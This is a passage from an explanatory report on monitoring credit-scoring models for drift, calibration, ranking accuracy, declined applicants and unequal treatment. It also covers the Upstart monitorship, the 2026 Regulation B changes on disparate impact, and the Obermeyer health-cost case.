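| 12 months or more | Defaults | Wrong estimates of risk, wrong ordering of applicants |

The invented lender receives about 476 applications per working day, so it can check for missing data daily. Suppose that after an update, its online form stops passing on how long applicants have been in their jobs. The share of applications with that field blank jumps from 2% to 60% overnight, and the software fills each blank with an average. The scores still look plausible, so the fault could last for months unless someone counts the blanks.

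Data about applicants can change even when the applicants haven't. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a score that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and looks up everyone's record for marketing, every applicant gains an enquiry and appears riskier.

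A lender can gather enough data on approvals and overrides within a few weeks to detect changes. With 10,000 applications a month and an approval rate of 60%, chance moves the rate by only about 1 percentage point either way, so a fall to 55% needs an explanation. Overrides may rise because loan officers have noticed something the model misses or because they have sales targets to meet, so the log should record the reason for each override.

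Missed payments in the first three months are the earliest evidence from borrowers themselves. They predict later defaults imperfectly, because someone who loses her job in month nine will have paid on time until then. Lenders usually count a borrower as in default after three missed payments within 12 months, according to du Pisanie and colleagues, so the full result for January's loans isn't known until the following January.

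### The population stability index

The most widely used measure of change in the applicant mix is the population stability index (PSI). Staff divide applicants into bands by score, or by a single fact such as income. They then compare each band's actual share of applicants now with its expected share, usually the one it had when the developers built the model:

*PSI* = sum over all bands of (*actual* − *expected*) × ln(*actual* / *expected*)

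where ln is the natural logarithm. A band whose share hasn't changed adds nothing, and any other band adds a positive amount. Suppose the lender's applicants become riskier:

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual/expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 30% | 20% | −0.10 | −0.405 | 0.041 |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

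The index is about 0.08. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 should be investigated, and anything higher may mean rebuilding the model. If the lender approves the whole low-risk band and three-fifths of the middle one, its approvals have fallen from 6,000 to 5,000 a month, but by this standard it could still report that its applicants are stable.

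*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the cut-offs to a 1994 work by Edward Lewis, who did not tie them to a particular size of shift or to the number of applicants. The number of applicants matters because, when nothing has changed, the index multiplied by that number roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bands. With three bands and *n* applicants, the index exceeds 5.99/*n* by chance in 5% of samples. That threshold is 0.12 for 50 applicants and 0.0006 for 10,000, so an index of 0.08 could easily be noise in a small branch but is overwhelming evidence of a shift in the lender's monthly total.

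Small samples produce many false alarms. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with ten equal bands and no real change, 24% of samples of 50 reached 0.25, the level meant to prompt a rebuild. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data, with an alarm at 0.2. The alarm went off every day with batches of 50 people, on about 12 days with batches of 150, and never with batches of 300 or more. The lender's daily total is large enough, but splitting it among ten branches would leave each with about 48 applications a day.

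When a real shift puts the population stability index near a cut-off, the test result is unreliable. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated a shift with an average index above 0.25, but 27.5% of the samples fell below that cut-off.

Replacing the cut-offs with an ordinary significance test causes the opposite problem, because with many customers the test flags even very small shifts. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and the test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%. Potgieter and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how large a shift is tolerable, such as 5 percentage points in any band, and testing whether the change exceeds it. This is better because the lender can base the tolerance on its effect on approvals or losses. The lender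 above would have to investigate, since two of its bands moved by 10 points.

### How a stable index can hide a failing model

The index does not measure repayment. If a rise in interest rates makes the same kinds of borrowers default more often, their scores stay the same and the index stays near zero. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) lists this as a known blind spot of measures based on the distribution of scores.

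*From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. Soon after the model entered use, there was a sharp drop in the share of flagged customers who actually left, and neither the PSI nor the counts of missing data explained the drop.

Two shifts can also cancel out. A lender might attract applicants with shorter credit histories but higher incomes, which would leave the average score unchanged. Calculating the index for each important fact as well as for the score would reveal both changes.

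Borrowers who learn how a credit score works can raise it without becoming more likely to repay. One interviewee in *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of people who work on credit scoring in Kenya, explained that customers could raise their credit limits by using their accounts more often. The pool of applicants would then look safer, and the lender would learn otherwise only when these borrowers failed to repay.

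### Comparing loans by month of lending

A default rate for the whole loan book is misleading when the amount of lending changes. Suppose 5% of last year's 20,000 loans have defaulted, and the lender then makes 20,000 more in a month. The overall rate halves to 2.5%, because the new borrowers haven't had time to miss three payments.

The lender can avoid this by grouping loans by the month it made them and comparing the groups at the same age. The table shows what the lender might see the following April, with 6,000 loans in each group.

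| Month of lending | Missed a payment by month 3 | Defaulted by month 6 | Defaulted by month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.0% | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| April | 1.1% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| July | 1.6% | 1.5% | Not yet known |
| October | 1.7% | 1.6% | Not yet known |

By month 3, 60 of January's borrowers had missed a payment, compared with 96 of July's. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 200 comparisons, so the lender had good evidence of a problem by October, nine months before July's loans turned a year old.

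A repayment problem that begins with loans made in July and continues in later ones suggests that the lending changed around then, such as the model version, the cutoff or the source of applicants. A recession would instead worsen repayment on loans of every age in the same calendar month, including those made in January.

### Calibration and ranking accuracy

Once the lender knows which loans defaulted, it can check whether the model predicted the right level of risk and ranked borrowers correctly. A model is calibrated if its predicted default rates match the actual ones. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100 customers with an average predicted risk of 5%, of whom about five should default. Chance could easily produce anything from one to nine defaults, so 100 loans are too few for a useful check. With 6,000 loans and an average prediction of 3%, the lender expects 180 defaults,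 and chance would typically put the count between about 154 and 206. A count of 240 would show that the model underestimates risk.

A model can predict the average default rate correctly and still be wrong about both low-risk and high-risk borrowers. Borrowers predicted to default at 1% might do so at 2%, while those predicted at 5% do so at 4%. One measure of this is the calibration slope, the coefficient from regressing actual outcomes on the model's predicted log odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predictions are too spread out. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), a recalibrated model had slopes between 0.87 and 1.14 across ten splits of data on home-equity credit lines, so a lender with a similar amount of data shouldn't treat a slope of 0.9 in one quarter as a fault.

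Outsiders can check calibration too. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) rebuilt a risk model from a financial technology lender's data and compared its predictions with actual defaults. The paper suggests that regulators could do the same, since lenders usually have data on each loan's interest rate and outcome.

Ranking accuracy measures whether borrowers who default had higher predicted risks than those who repay. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen repayer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Many lenders also use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which compares the shares of defaulters and repayers whose predicted risk is above a threshold and takes the largest gap at any threshold. If 70% of defaulters and 30% of repayers have predicted risks above 3%, the gap at that threshold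 is 40 percentage points.

A model's ranking of borrowers and its probability scale can fail separately, and they need different repairs. If a recession doubles every borrower's risk, the ranking stays the same but the probabilities are too low, so the lender can recalibrate by treating an old score of 4% as 8%. If many applicants start overstating their incomes, the scores no longer separate some good borrowers from bad ones, and recalibrating can't restore the lost information. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tests the ranking and the probability scale separately.

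### Finding out why ranking accuracy fell

Ranking accuracy can fall for reasons other than a flaw in the model. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes ruling out other causes in a fixed order, starting with chance. Suppose the lender's KS statistic drops from 0.40 to 0.34 between one year's loans and the next, a 15% fall that exceeds its internal limit of 10%. Staff resample both years' loans many times and recalculate the fall each time. With about 2,160 defaults in a year, the 95% interval for the fall runs from roughly 8.5% to 21.5%. The decline is real, but the interval includes 10%, so Wang would have the lender monitor more often and not yet call it a breach. A comparison of single months, with about 180 defaults in each, couldn't distinguish a 15% fall from no change.

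If the whole interval lies beyond the limit, staff next check whether the mix of products and sales channels has changed. For example, the score may rank online applicants less accurately, and their share of loans may have grown from 30% to 60%. Staff reweight the earlier year's loans to match the new mix and recalculate the statistic. If the earlier year's figure falls to 0.35, the change in mix explains most of the fall between the two years. Staff then reweight for applicants' characteristics and attribute any remaining fall to the model.

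The order is sensible because it starts with the explanations that are easiest to check. But Wang tested the method only on simulated data, and requiring the whole interval to exceed the limit reduces false alarms but delays detection. The remainder may also have a cause outside the model, such as a change in how the lender chases late payments.

Changing the cutoff can also change the statistic, because the lender calculates it only from loans it made. A stricter cutoff leaves a more similar group of borrowers, who are harder for any model to rank.

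### The applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

The invented lender approves 6,000 of its 10,000 monthly applicants and never learns whether the other 4,000 would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The lender therefore can't tell how many good borrowers it turns away, and the accuracy it measures on approved loans may not hold for all applicants.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusual data from Monedo, an online lender that employed several of the researchers. Monedo had approved 1,967 applicants for small loans in Spain at random. Of these, 66% went at least three months without paying, compared with 39% of the borrowers Monedo had chosen normally. At Monedo's usual acceptance rate, which the researchers put at 20–40%, these figures imply that about 73–84% of the people it declined would have defaulted and the other 16–27%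 would have repaid.

Ignoring declined applicants can make a model look far better than it is. In a simulation by the same researchers, a test on accepted applicants alone predicted that 1.4% of the loans the model approved would go bad, but 21% of the loans it approved for new applicants did.

### Estimating what the declined would have done

The cheapest remedy is to infer statistically whether declined applicants would have repaid. The crudest method assumes that all of them would have defaulted. When Kozodoi and colleagues retrained Monedo's model on that assumption, its AUC on the random sample fell from 0.80 to 0.67. Their own method, which infers outcomes only for carefully selected applicants, raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.82. Other methods changed it by less than 0.01 or lowered it.

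Inference was more useful for estimating the model's accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned each declined applicant an outcome, using an existing score to set the chance of default, and calculated the accuracy for approved and declined applicants together. They repeated this many times and averaged the results, which reduced the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.12 to 0.01.

This method depends on the existing score being roughly right about declined applicants, which is one of the things the lender wants to check. If their average predicted risk is 15%, the random outcomes will average 15% whether their true risk is 10% or 30%. The method also works less well when officers refuse people for reasons missing from the data. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so a lender whose officers often override the score is unlikely to get such good results.

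Other lenders' repayment data provide real outcomes, but only for declined applicants who borrowed elsewhere. Suppose 2,400 of the 4,000 did so and 12% of them defaulted. The default rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 7% to 47%, depending on how many of the other 1,600 would have defaulted. Those who did borrow may have paid 20% interest instead of 12%, which makes default more likely. The lender must also keep records on people it refused, and Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge that this raises difficult privacy questions.

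A credit bureau's score is a weaker substitute for actual repayments. When Kozodoi and colleagues used bureau scores to label declined applicants, the retrained model did slightly worse overall than one trained without those applicants.

### Lending to a random sample of the declined

Of these methods, only approving a small random sample of the people the model would refuse shows whether they repay this lender's loans. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, calls a comparison on such data the "acid test" of any inference about declined applicants, but says it is very costly.

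The size of the sample determines what the lender learns. If 15% of the declined would default, the 95% interval for a sample of *n* loans is about

15% ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / *n*)

which gives 7% to 23% for 80 loans and 11.5% to 18.5% for 400. Suppose a default costs the lender $6,000 and a repaid loan earns it $400 after funding and running costs, which makes lending break even at a default rate of about 6%. With 80 loans, 12 defaults cost $72,000 and 68 repaid loans earn $27,200, for a net cost of about $45,000. With 400 loans, the net cost is $224,000. Five times the money makes the interval a little less than half as wide.

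If a lender refuses 48,000 people a year, 400 loans would cover fewer than one in a hundred of them. A sample of 400 is enough to show that declined applicants default at 40% rather than 15%, but not to decide whether to move the cutoff slightly.

The test can also harm borrowers. In the larger sample, 60 of the 400 people would default, which would damage their credit records for years. About 1,300 of the borrowers Monedo approved at random defaulted, though their loans were small. The other 340 people in the larger sample would repay, and each might save about $1,400 by borrowing at 12% instead of 20%. A lender that never tests its refusals may also keep turning away people who would repay.

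The main ethical objection is that a borrower may reasonably take approval as a sign that the lender thinks she can afford the loan, when its model predicted that she couldn't. The lender should therefore tell these borrowers that they are part of a trial, even if that slightly changes who accepts. It can also exclude people who clearly couldn't meet the payments, although the results then won't apply to them, and offer easier terms to anyone who falls behind.

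Drawing more of the sample from just above the cutoff reduces the harm and produces evidence about the applicants whose decisions could most plausibly change. The lender has to select at random within each score band and record the rate, so that staff can weight the results back to the whole group. If loan officers choose the 400 most promising files, the default rate on those loans will be a poor guide to the rest.

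### Running a rival model in parallel

A lender can also run a second model on every application without acting on its recommendations. The Federal Reserve's guidance accepts comparison with other models as one way to assess a model whose theory is hard to evaluate directly. The lender has to log the second model's score on the day of the application, because a score calculated a year later might use information that wasn't available at the time.

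Suppose each model approves 6,000 of the month's 10,000 applicants, and the lender follows its current one.

| | Rival approves | Rival declines |
|---|---|---|
| Current model approves | 5,500 loans, 135 defaults | 500 loans, 45 defaults |
| Current model declines | 500 people, outcomes unknown | 3,500 people, outcomes unknown |

Borrowers whom both models approved defaulted at a rate of 2.5%, compared with 9% for those the rival would have declined. The rival correctly rated the second group as riskier. But the lender can't conclude that switching would reduce its losses, because it has no repayment data for the 500 people the rival would have approved instead, who might default at 12%. A trial of random approvals would be especially useful among those 500, because the choice between the models depends on their default rate.

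### How quickly credit models decay

Recent studies agree that models get worse if they aren't updated, but they don't establish a standard rate of decay. *PDx* (2025) compared a fixed credit model with a system that keeps updating its models over 12 production cycles. For car loans, the updated system performed 3.1% better by the twelfth cycle and caught 9.2% more bad loans. The paper proposes the system it tests, so these gains may be larger than another lender would get.

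Retraining only partly offsets a model's decline over time. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a study of fraud detection, a fixed model's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. F1 combines the share of frauds a model catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. Retrained models scored 6–10% higher than the fixed one but also declined. Fraudsters change their methods deliberately, so ordinary credit models may well decay more slowly. However, a retrained credit model has another weakness, because it is trained mostly on data from people the previous model approved.

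A retrained model can also start relying on different facts. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) trained a new model for each year and tracked how much income, debt and other facts contributed to its predictions. If income loses half its influence in one year, staff should find out before using the new model whether borrowers changed or the income data deteriorated.

Lenders vary widely in how they maintain their models. *Risk, Data, Alignment* describes one large Kenyan bank that maintained at least 25 models, and another lender that updated its models less regularly and relied more on its assumptions about borrowers' psychology. A lender can decide how often to retrain by testing last year's model on this year's loans. This test costs little and measures how much the model's accuracy has declined for the lender's own borrowers.

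### Language models as credit assessors

A language model can estimate the chance of default without any training on past loans. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) asked several models for the probability that a borrower would repay, and separately whether each fact about the borrower would help, harm or not affect the application. A lender can ask both questions to check whether the facts a model labels as important change its estimates.

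The estimates themselves may be poor. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model with a simple prompt predicted loan status with an AUC of 0.505, barely better than guessing, while XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, reached 0.643. The best combination of GPT's forecasts of loan returns with the conventional model's gave GPT's a weight of less than 2%. The prompt was a first attempt, so these results are not the best the model could do.

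The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language model, because the conventional model was trained on past loans. It is still the relevant one for a lender with such records. Newer language models may do better, but a lender should test them on its own loans before assuming so. The test should use recent loans, because a model's training data may include the outcomes in an old public dataset.

Some studies of language models in lending don't measure repayment at all. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested five older models on small-business loan decisions and had three experts assess 70 samples. The experts agreed most about the decisions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. Their agreement is evidence that the decisions looked reasonable to professionals, but it doesn't show whether the borrowers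 repaid.

Language models may be better suited to reading documents. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 papers and describes models that analyse text such as company disclosures and analysts' reports. A lender could use a language model to extract income and debts from bank statements, then enter those figures into its usual scoring model. Staff could then check the figures against the documents the same day.

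A lender that lets a language model estimate risk has a harder monitoring problem, because the supplier may withdraw a version before its first year of loans has produced repayment results. The lender can run the replacement on last year's applications and compare its estimates with whether those borrowers repaid. The lender will still have no repayment outcomes for the applicants the old version declined.

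## Checking for unequal treatment and for the wrong target

Ordinary accuracy checks miss two kinds of fault. A credit score can rank borrowers well and predict the right number of defaults, yet lead a lender to refuse far more applicants in one group than in another. A model can also accurately predict the wrong thing, as when a hospital wants to find its sickest patients but its software identifies the most expensive ones.

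### The adverse impact ratio

The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by that of a comparison group, usually the group with the highest rate. Suppose 7,500 of the invented lender's 10,000 monthly applicants belong to group A and 2,500 to group B. The lender approves 4,800 people in group A (64%) and 1,200 in group B (48%), so the ratio is 0.48/0.64, or 0.75. At group A's approval rate, 1,600 people in group B would have got loans.

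US employment regulators have used 0.8 as a rule of thumb since 1978, and lenders often use it too. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but 0.8 is not a legal limit on credit decisions. The lender has enough applicants to rule out chance, since the 95% interval for its ratio runs from about 0.72 to 0.78. A branch with 100 applicants and the same approval rates would have an interval of about 0.5 to 1.2.

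The ratio can also look reassuring when nearly everyone gets a loan. Approval rates of 98% for group A and 92% for group B give a ratio of 0.94, yet the lender refuses group B four times as often. Staff should therefore report refusal rates too.

A low ratio of approval rates doesn't prove discrimination. Suppose the lender approves 80% of higher-income applicants and 40% of lower-income ones, whichever group they belong to. If 60% of group A and 20% of group B have higher incomes, the approval rates are 64% and 48%. The lender may still be treating applicants unfairly if it gives income more weight than repayment records justify. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove fairness either, because equal approval rates are only one of several notions of fairness, and satisfying one can rule out another (Caro and Nelson, 2024).

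### Comparing errors as well as approvals

The lender sees the conflict between notions of fairness as soon as it compares its mistakes across the two groups. Suppose that in each group, 3% of approved borrowers default, and a trial of random approvals suggests that 15% of refused applicants would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 4,656 | 1,164 |
| Approved and defaulted | 144 | 36 |
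| Refused, would have repaid | 2,295 | 1,105 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 405 | 195 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 33% | 49% |

The default rate among approved applicants is the same in both groups, as is the rate among refused applicants. But someone in group B who would have repaid is much more likely to be turned away. When the groups' overall default rates differ (here they are about 7% and 9%), no imperfect model can match the groups on these two rates and also refuse the same share of good borrowers and approve the same share of bad borrowers in each group. The institution has to decide which errors matter most, preferably before it sees the results.

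The easiest comparison uses loans the lender has already made. Staff take borrowers with predicted default risks of 4–6% and compare their actual default rates by group. If group A defaults at 5% and group B at 3%, the model overstates group B's risk, and the lender is probably refusing people in group B it should approve. Comparing all approved borrowers is less reliable, because the group with more very safe applicants will have a lower average default rate even if the model treats everyone alike.

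Filling in the two rows for refused applicants requires a trial, and a small one would give imprecise estimates. A random sample of 400 refused applicants would include about 130 from group B, and the margin of error on a 15% default rate in that group would be about 6 percentage points.

### Estimating groups when the lender doesn't hold the data

US lenders generally can't ask about race when someone applies for a personal loan, although mortgage lenders must. Many estimate it from surnames and addresses using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The probability that an applicant belongs to a group is proportional to

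(share of people with her surname who belong to the group) × (share of the group who live in her neighbourhood)

Suppose 40% of people with her surname belong to group B and 60% to group A, and people in group B are three times as likely as people in group A to live in her neighbourhood. Her odds of belonging to group B rather than group A are then 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 2 to 1, which is a 67% chance.

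Mistakes in these estimates can hide a gap. Suppose the method puts 500 people from each of groups A and B into the other group, and these people are approved at their true group's rate. The estimated approval rates are then 62.9% and 51.2%, and the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the usual threshold.

The error can also go the other way. People from group A who live in mostly group B neighbourhoods may have lower incomes than the rest of group A. If the lender approved 40% of those 500, and 60% of the misclassified people from group B, the estimated ratio would be 0.67. Staff can use the probabilities as weights instead of assigning each person to one group, but this doesn't remove errors linked to income. A better check is to run the method on people whose group is known, such as the lender's mortgage applicants if it has any, and compare the estimated ratio with the true one.

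### Matched applications

A matched-application test submits the same application twice with only a group marker changed, such as a name. Both versions have the same income, so income cannot explain a different decision. The test suits loan officers and language models, which may react to a name as GPT-5.2 reacted to gender labels.

The lender could test its call-centre software by running 500 customer files twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. Suppose the suggested repayment plan is the same for 430 files, worse for the group B name in 45, and worse for the group A name in 25. If the names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The test needs many names for each group, because a single name may suggest social class or age as well as race.

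A credit-scoring model that never receives the applicant's name will always pass this test, but it can still rely on facts that differ between groups, such as where someone lives or studied. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over this kind of problem. She alleged that its refinancing model had used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage in approvals and loan terms. She also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects, and that a separate rule automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest agreed to test its models and set up written rules for overseeing them. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

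Staff can test for a variable like this by removing it, refitting the model and scoring last month's applicants again. If the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.82 and the model predicts about as well, the variable lowers group B's approval rate relative to the comparison group's and adds little accuracy.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Removing one variable is the simplest way to look for a less discriminatory model, one that works as well but has smaller gaps between groups. Such models often exist because many combinations of facts predict default about equally well, which researchers call model multiplicity. Black et al. (2024) examine the legal implications, including whether lenders have a duty to search for such models.

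The lender might train 200 versions of its score, leaving out different variables, changing the settings, or adding a penalty for gaps between groups. Staff test each version on loans not used to build it. Suppose one version, with a cutoff that still approves 6,000 people a month, approves 4,700 in group A and 1,300 in group B. The ratio rises to 0.83, and expected defaults rise from 180 to 186. At the earlier figures of $6,000 lost per default and $400 earned per repaid loan, the change costs $38,400 a month.

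It is hard to tell whether this version counts as equally accurate. Chance alone moves the monthly number of defaults by about 26 either way, so the lender couldn't confirm the extra six from a month's loans, or even a year's. The lender also has no repayment records for the people only the new version would approve. The best of 200 versions will have done well partly by luck, so staff should test it again on fresh loans before adopting it.

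The law doesn't settle the question either. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) describes the legal definitions as unclear. On the strictest reading, an alternative must perform as well as the original on the measure the lender trained its model to optimise. The version that costs $38,400 a month would probably fail that test, even though 100 more people in group B get a loan each month under it.

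### Upstart and its monitor

Upstart, an online lending company, and its outside monitor disagreed over this point. Upstart's agreement with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil rights organisation, and the Student Borrower Protection Center put a law firm in charge of independently testing whether Upstart's model had an adverse impact on any protected group and, if so, whether a less discriminatory alternative could keep its predictive power. Terms set by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, similarly required Upstart to give notice of significant model changes, test accuracy by group and research alternatives.

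Relman Colfax, the monitoring firm, found that Upstart approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. It had not adjusted for creditworthiness, so it treated the gap as a reason to search for alternative models rather than proof of a violation. By September 2022 it had found an alternative that would probably have worked, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete. Relman Colfax therefore recommended applying the method to the current model and later ones. Any institution can have the same problem if its tests take longer than the interval between updates.

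The monitorship ended in March 2024. According to the joint statement in the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), the monitor found no evidence that variables in the model acted as close stand-ins for protected groups, and no gaps in pricing. The monitor still found an approval gap for Black applicants. Upstart had adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations. The company responded that such approval gaps are an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity, as reported in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

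Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, reached an impasse over accuracy. Upstart said the change the monitor favoured would make its model less accurate. In a reply quoted in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024), the monitor called the matter "critical" and objected to rejecting any alternative whose measured performance isn't exactly equal, however uncertain the measurement. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) proposed judging alternatives against a range of performance instead.

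The monitor has the better argument about exact equality, because two runs of the same training method can differ slightly in accuracy without either being unfit for use. But if the acceptable range is based on statistical uncertainty, a lender with few loans will have a wide range, and a much worse model could fall within it. A limit fixed in advance in dollars or defaults avoids both problems. The invented lender could agree to accept up to ten extra expected defaults a month, which would let it adopt the version with six.

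### What changed in Regulation B

Lenders now have less legal reason to run these searches. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. From 1977 Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognised an "effects test", also known as disparate impact. Under this test, a neutral practice could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group more than others and the lender could reasonably have met its business need in a less harmful way. An amendment described in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summary removed the test and states that the Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability.

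The change has been in force since July 21, 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the regulation still forbids lenders from intentionally favouring or disadvantaging people by using neutral criteria as stand-ins for race or another protected characteristic. The CFPB therefore no longer considers a ratio of 0.75 a violation when there is no evidence of intent. The Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026) adds that the agency closed every open examination and investigation that relied on disparate impact.

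The CFPB's main reason is the wording of the Act. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court allowed effects-based claims under housing and age discrimination laws because those laws include phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect". The Act forbids credit discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, which the CFPB reads as referring to intent. The agency also argued that liability for effects could push lenders to balance decisions by race, which might be unconstitutional. Lawyers writing for Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) welcome the greater certainty and say lenders can now use advanced models with more confidence.

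Critics read the same wording differently. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argues that the Supreme Court approved the effects test in an employment case involving similar wording, and that Congress had that case in mind when it wrote the credit law. Congress then amended the law several times without removing the test. The article also warns that opaque AI models make the protection more necessary. The CFPB accepted that some consumers may face greater barriers to credit. It also lacked the data to quantify the savings it expects for lenders, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

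The legal argument could go either way, but an intent standard is a poor fit for statistical models because a score trained on past loans can penalise a group without anyone having chosen that result. Comparing outcomes is the main way to discover this. Husch Blackwell notes that the CFPB still allows lenders to estimate applicants' groups and monitor outcomes, so the rule doesn't prevent these checks, though it removes one of the penalties for skipping them.

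### The lawsuits and the law that remains

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, DC, on May 27, 2026. According to Mondaq (2026), they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the parties will file written arguments until January 12, 2027. Mondaq also expects an appeal whoever wins, and says the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (Perera, 2026) reports the agency's defence that the challenge is largely a disagreement over policy.

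The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second case on October 29 in Massachusetts, according to NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026) says the plaintiffs also dispute the acting director's authority to issue the rule. Private borrowers can still sue lenders under the Act and argue that it covers discriminatory effects. Courts don't have to defer to the CFPB's reading. Husch Blackwell notes that no federal appeals court has definitively rejected such claims.

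Mortgage lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Act covers it. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to remove its disparate impact regulations, but Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) explains that liability would survive through court precedent. The invented lender makes unsecured personal loans, which the Act generally doesn't cover, so its exposure depends mostly on where its borrowers live.

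Several states, including New York, California and Massachusetts, allow claims based on effects, so Massachusetts could still pursue a lender over facts like those alleged against Earnest. A new Illinois law will allow such claims more explicitly from January 1, 2027. Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026) explains that the law prohibits a lending criterion with a discriminatory effect if it isn't necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest or if another practice could serve that interest. A record of the search through 200 models would be useful evidence of whether there was such an alternative. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Illinois Enacts Disparate Impact Standard for Credit Decisions* (2026) notes that Illinois doesn't define "financial institution", so it's unclear whether the law covers lenders that aren't banks.

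State law is also being challenged. New Jersey adopted disparate-impact rules in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to overturn them. National Law Review's *MBA Sues New Jersey Over Disparate Impact Rule* reports the association's argument that the rules lack safeguards the Supreme Court requires, such as proof that a specific policy caused the disparity. But NFHA (2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September promising to keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending. A lender operating in several states would be unwise to stop monitoring.

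### When the model predicts the wrong thing

A model can pass every comparison between groups and still serve its purpose badly, because an institution often can't record the outcome it cares about and has the model predict a different one. The lender's score, for example, predicts whether someone will miss three payments within 12 months. A borrower who keeps up her payments by falling behind on rent counts as a success, although she couldn't afford the loan.

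To check, monitors can take people with the same score and compare them on a second measure closer to the real aim. The lender could ask 1,000 borrowers with predicted risks of 2–3% whether the loan had made them fall behind on other bills, which repayment records alone would not show. If 10% of group A and 25% of group B said yes, the score would be a poor guide to affordability, particularly for group B.

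### Health-care cost in place of need

The best-known example comes from US hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors, 2019) examined commercial software that helped choose patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

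The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so checking it against its own target would have revealed little wrong. The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the score where patients were automatically identified for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, about 4.8 each compared with 3.8. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, and the software treated lower spending as lower need. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

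The researchers worked with the manufacturer to try a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. It reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. This was a test on data, and the study didn't follow which version hospitals later used. The case is now mainly a lesson in method, because the fault lay in a single choice of target and changing it removed most of the fault.

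### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

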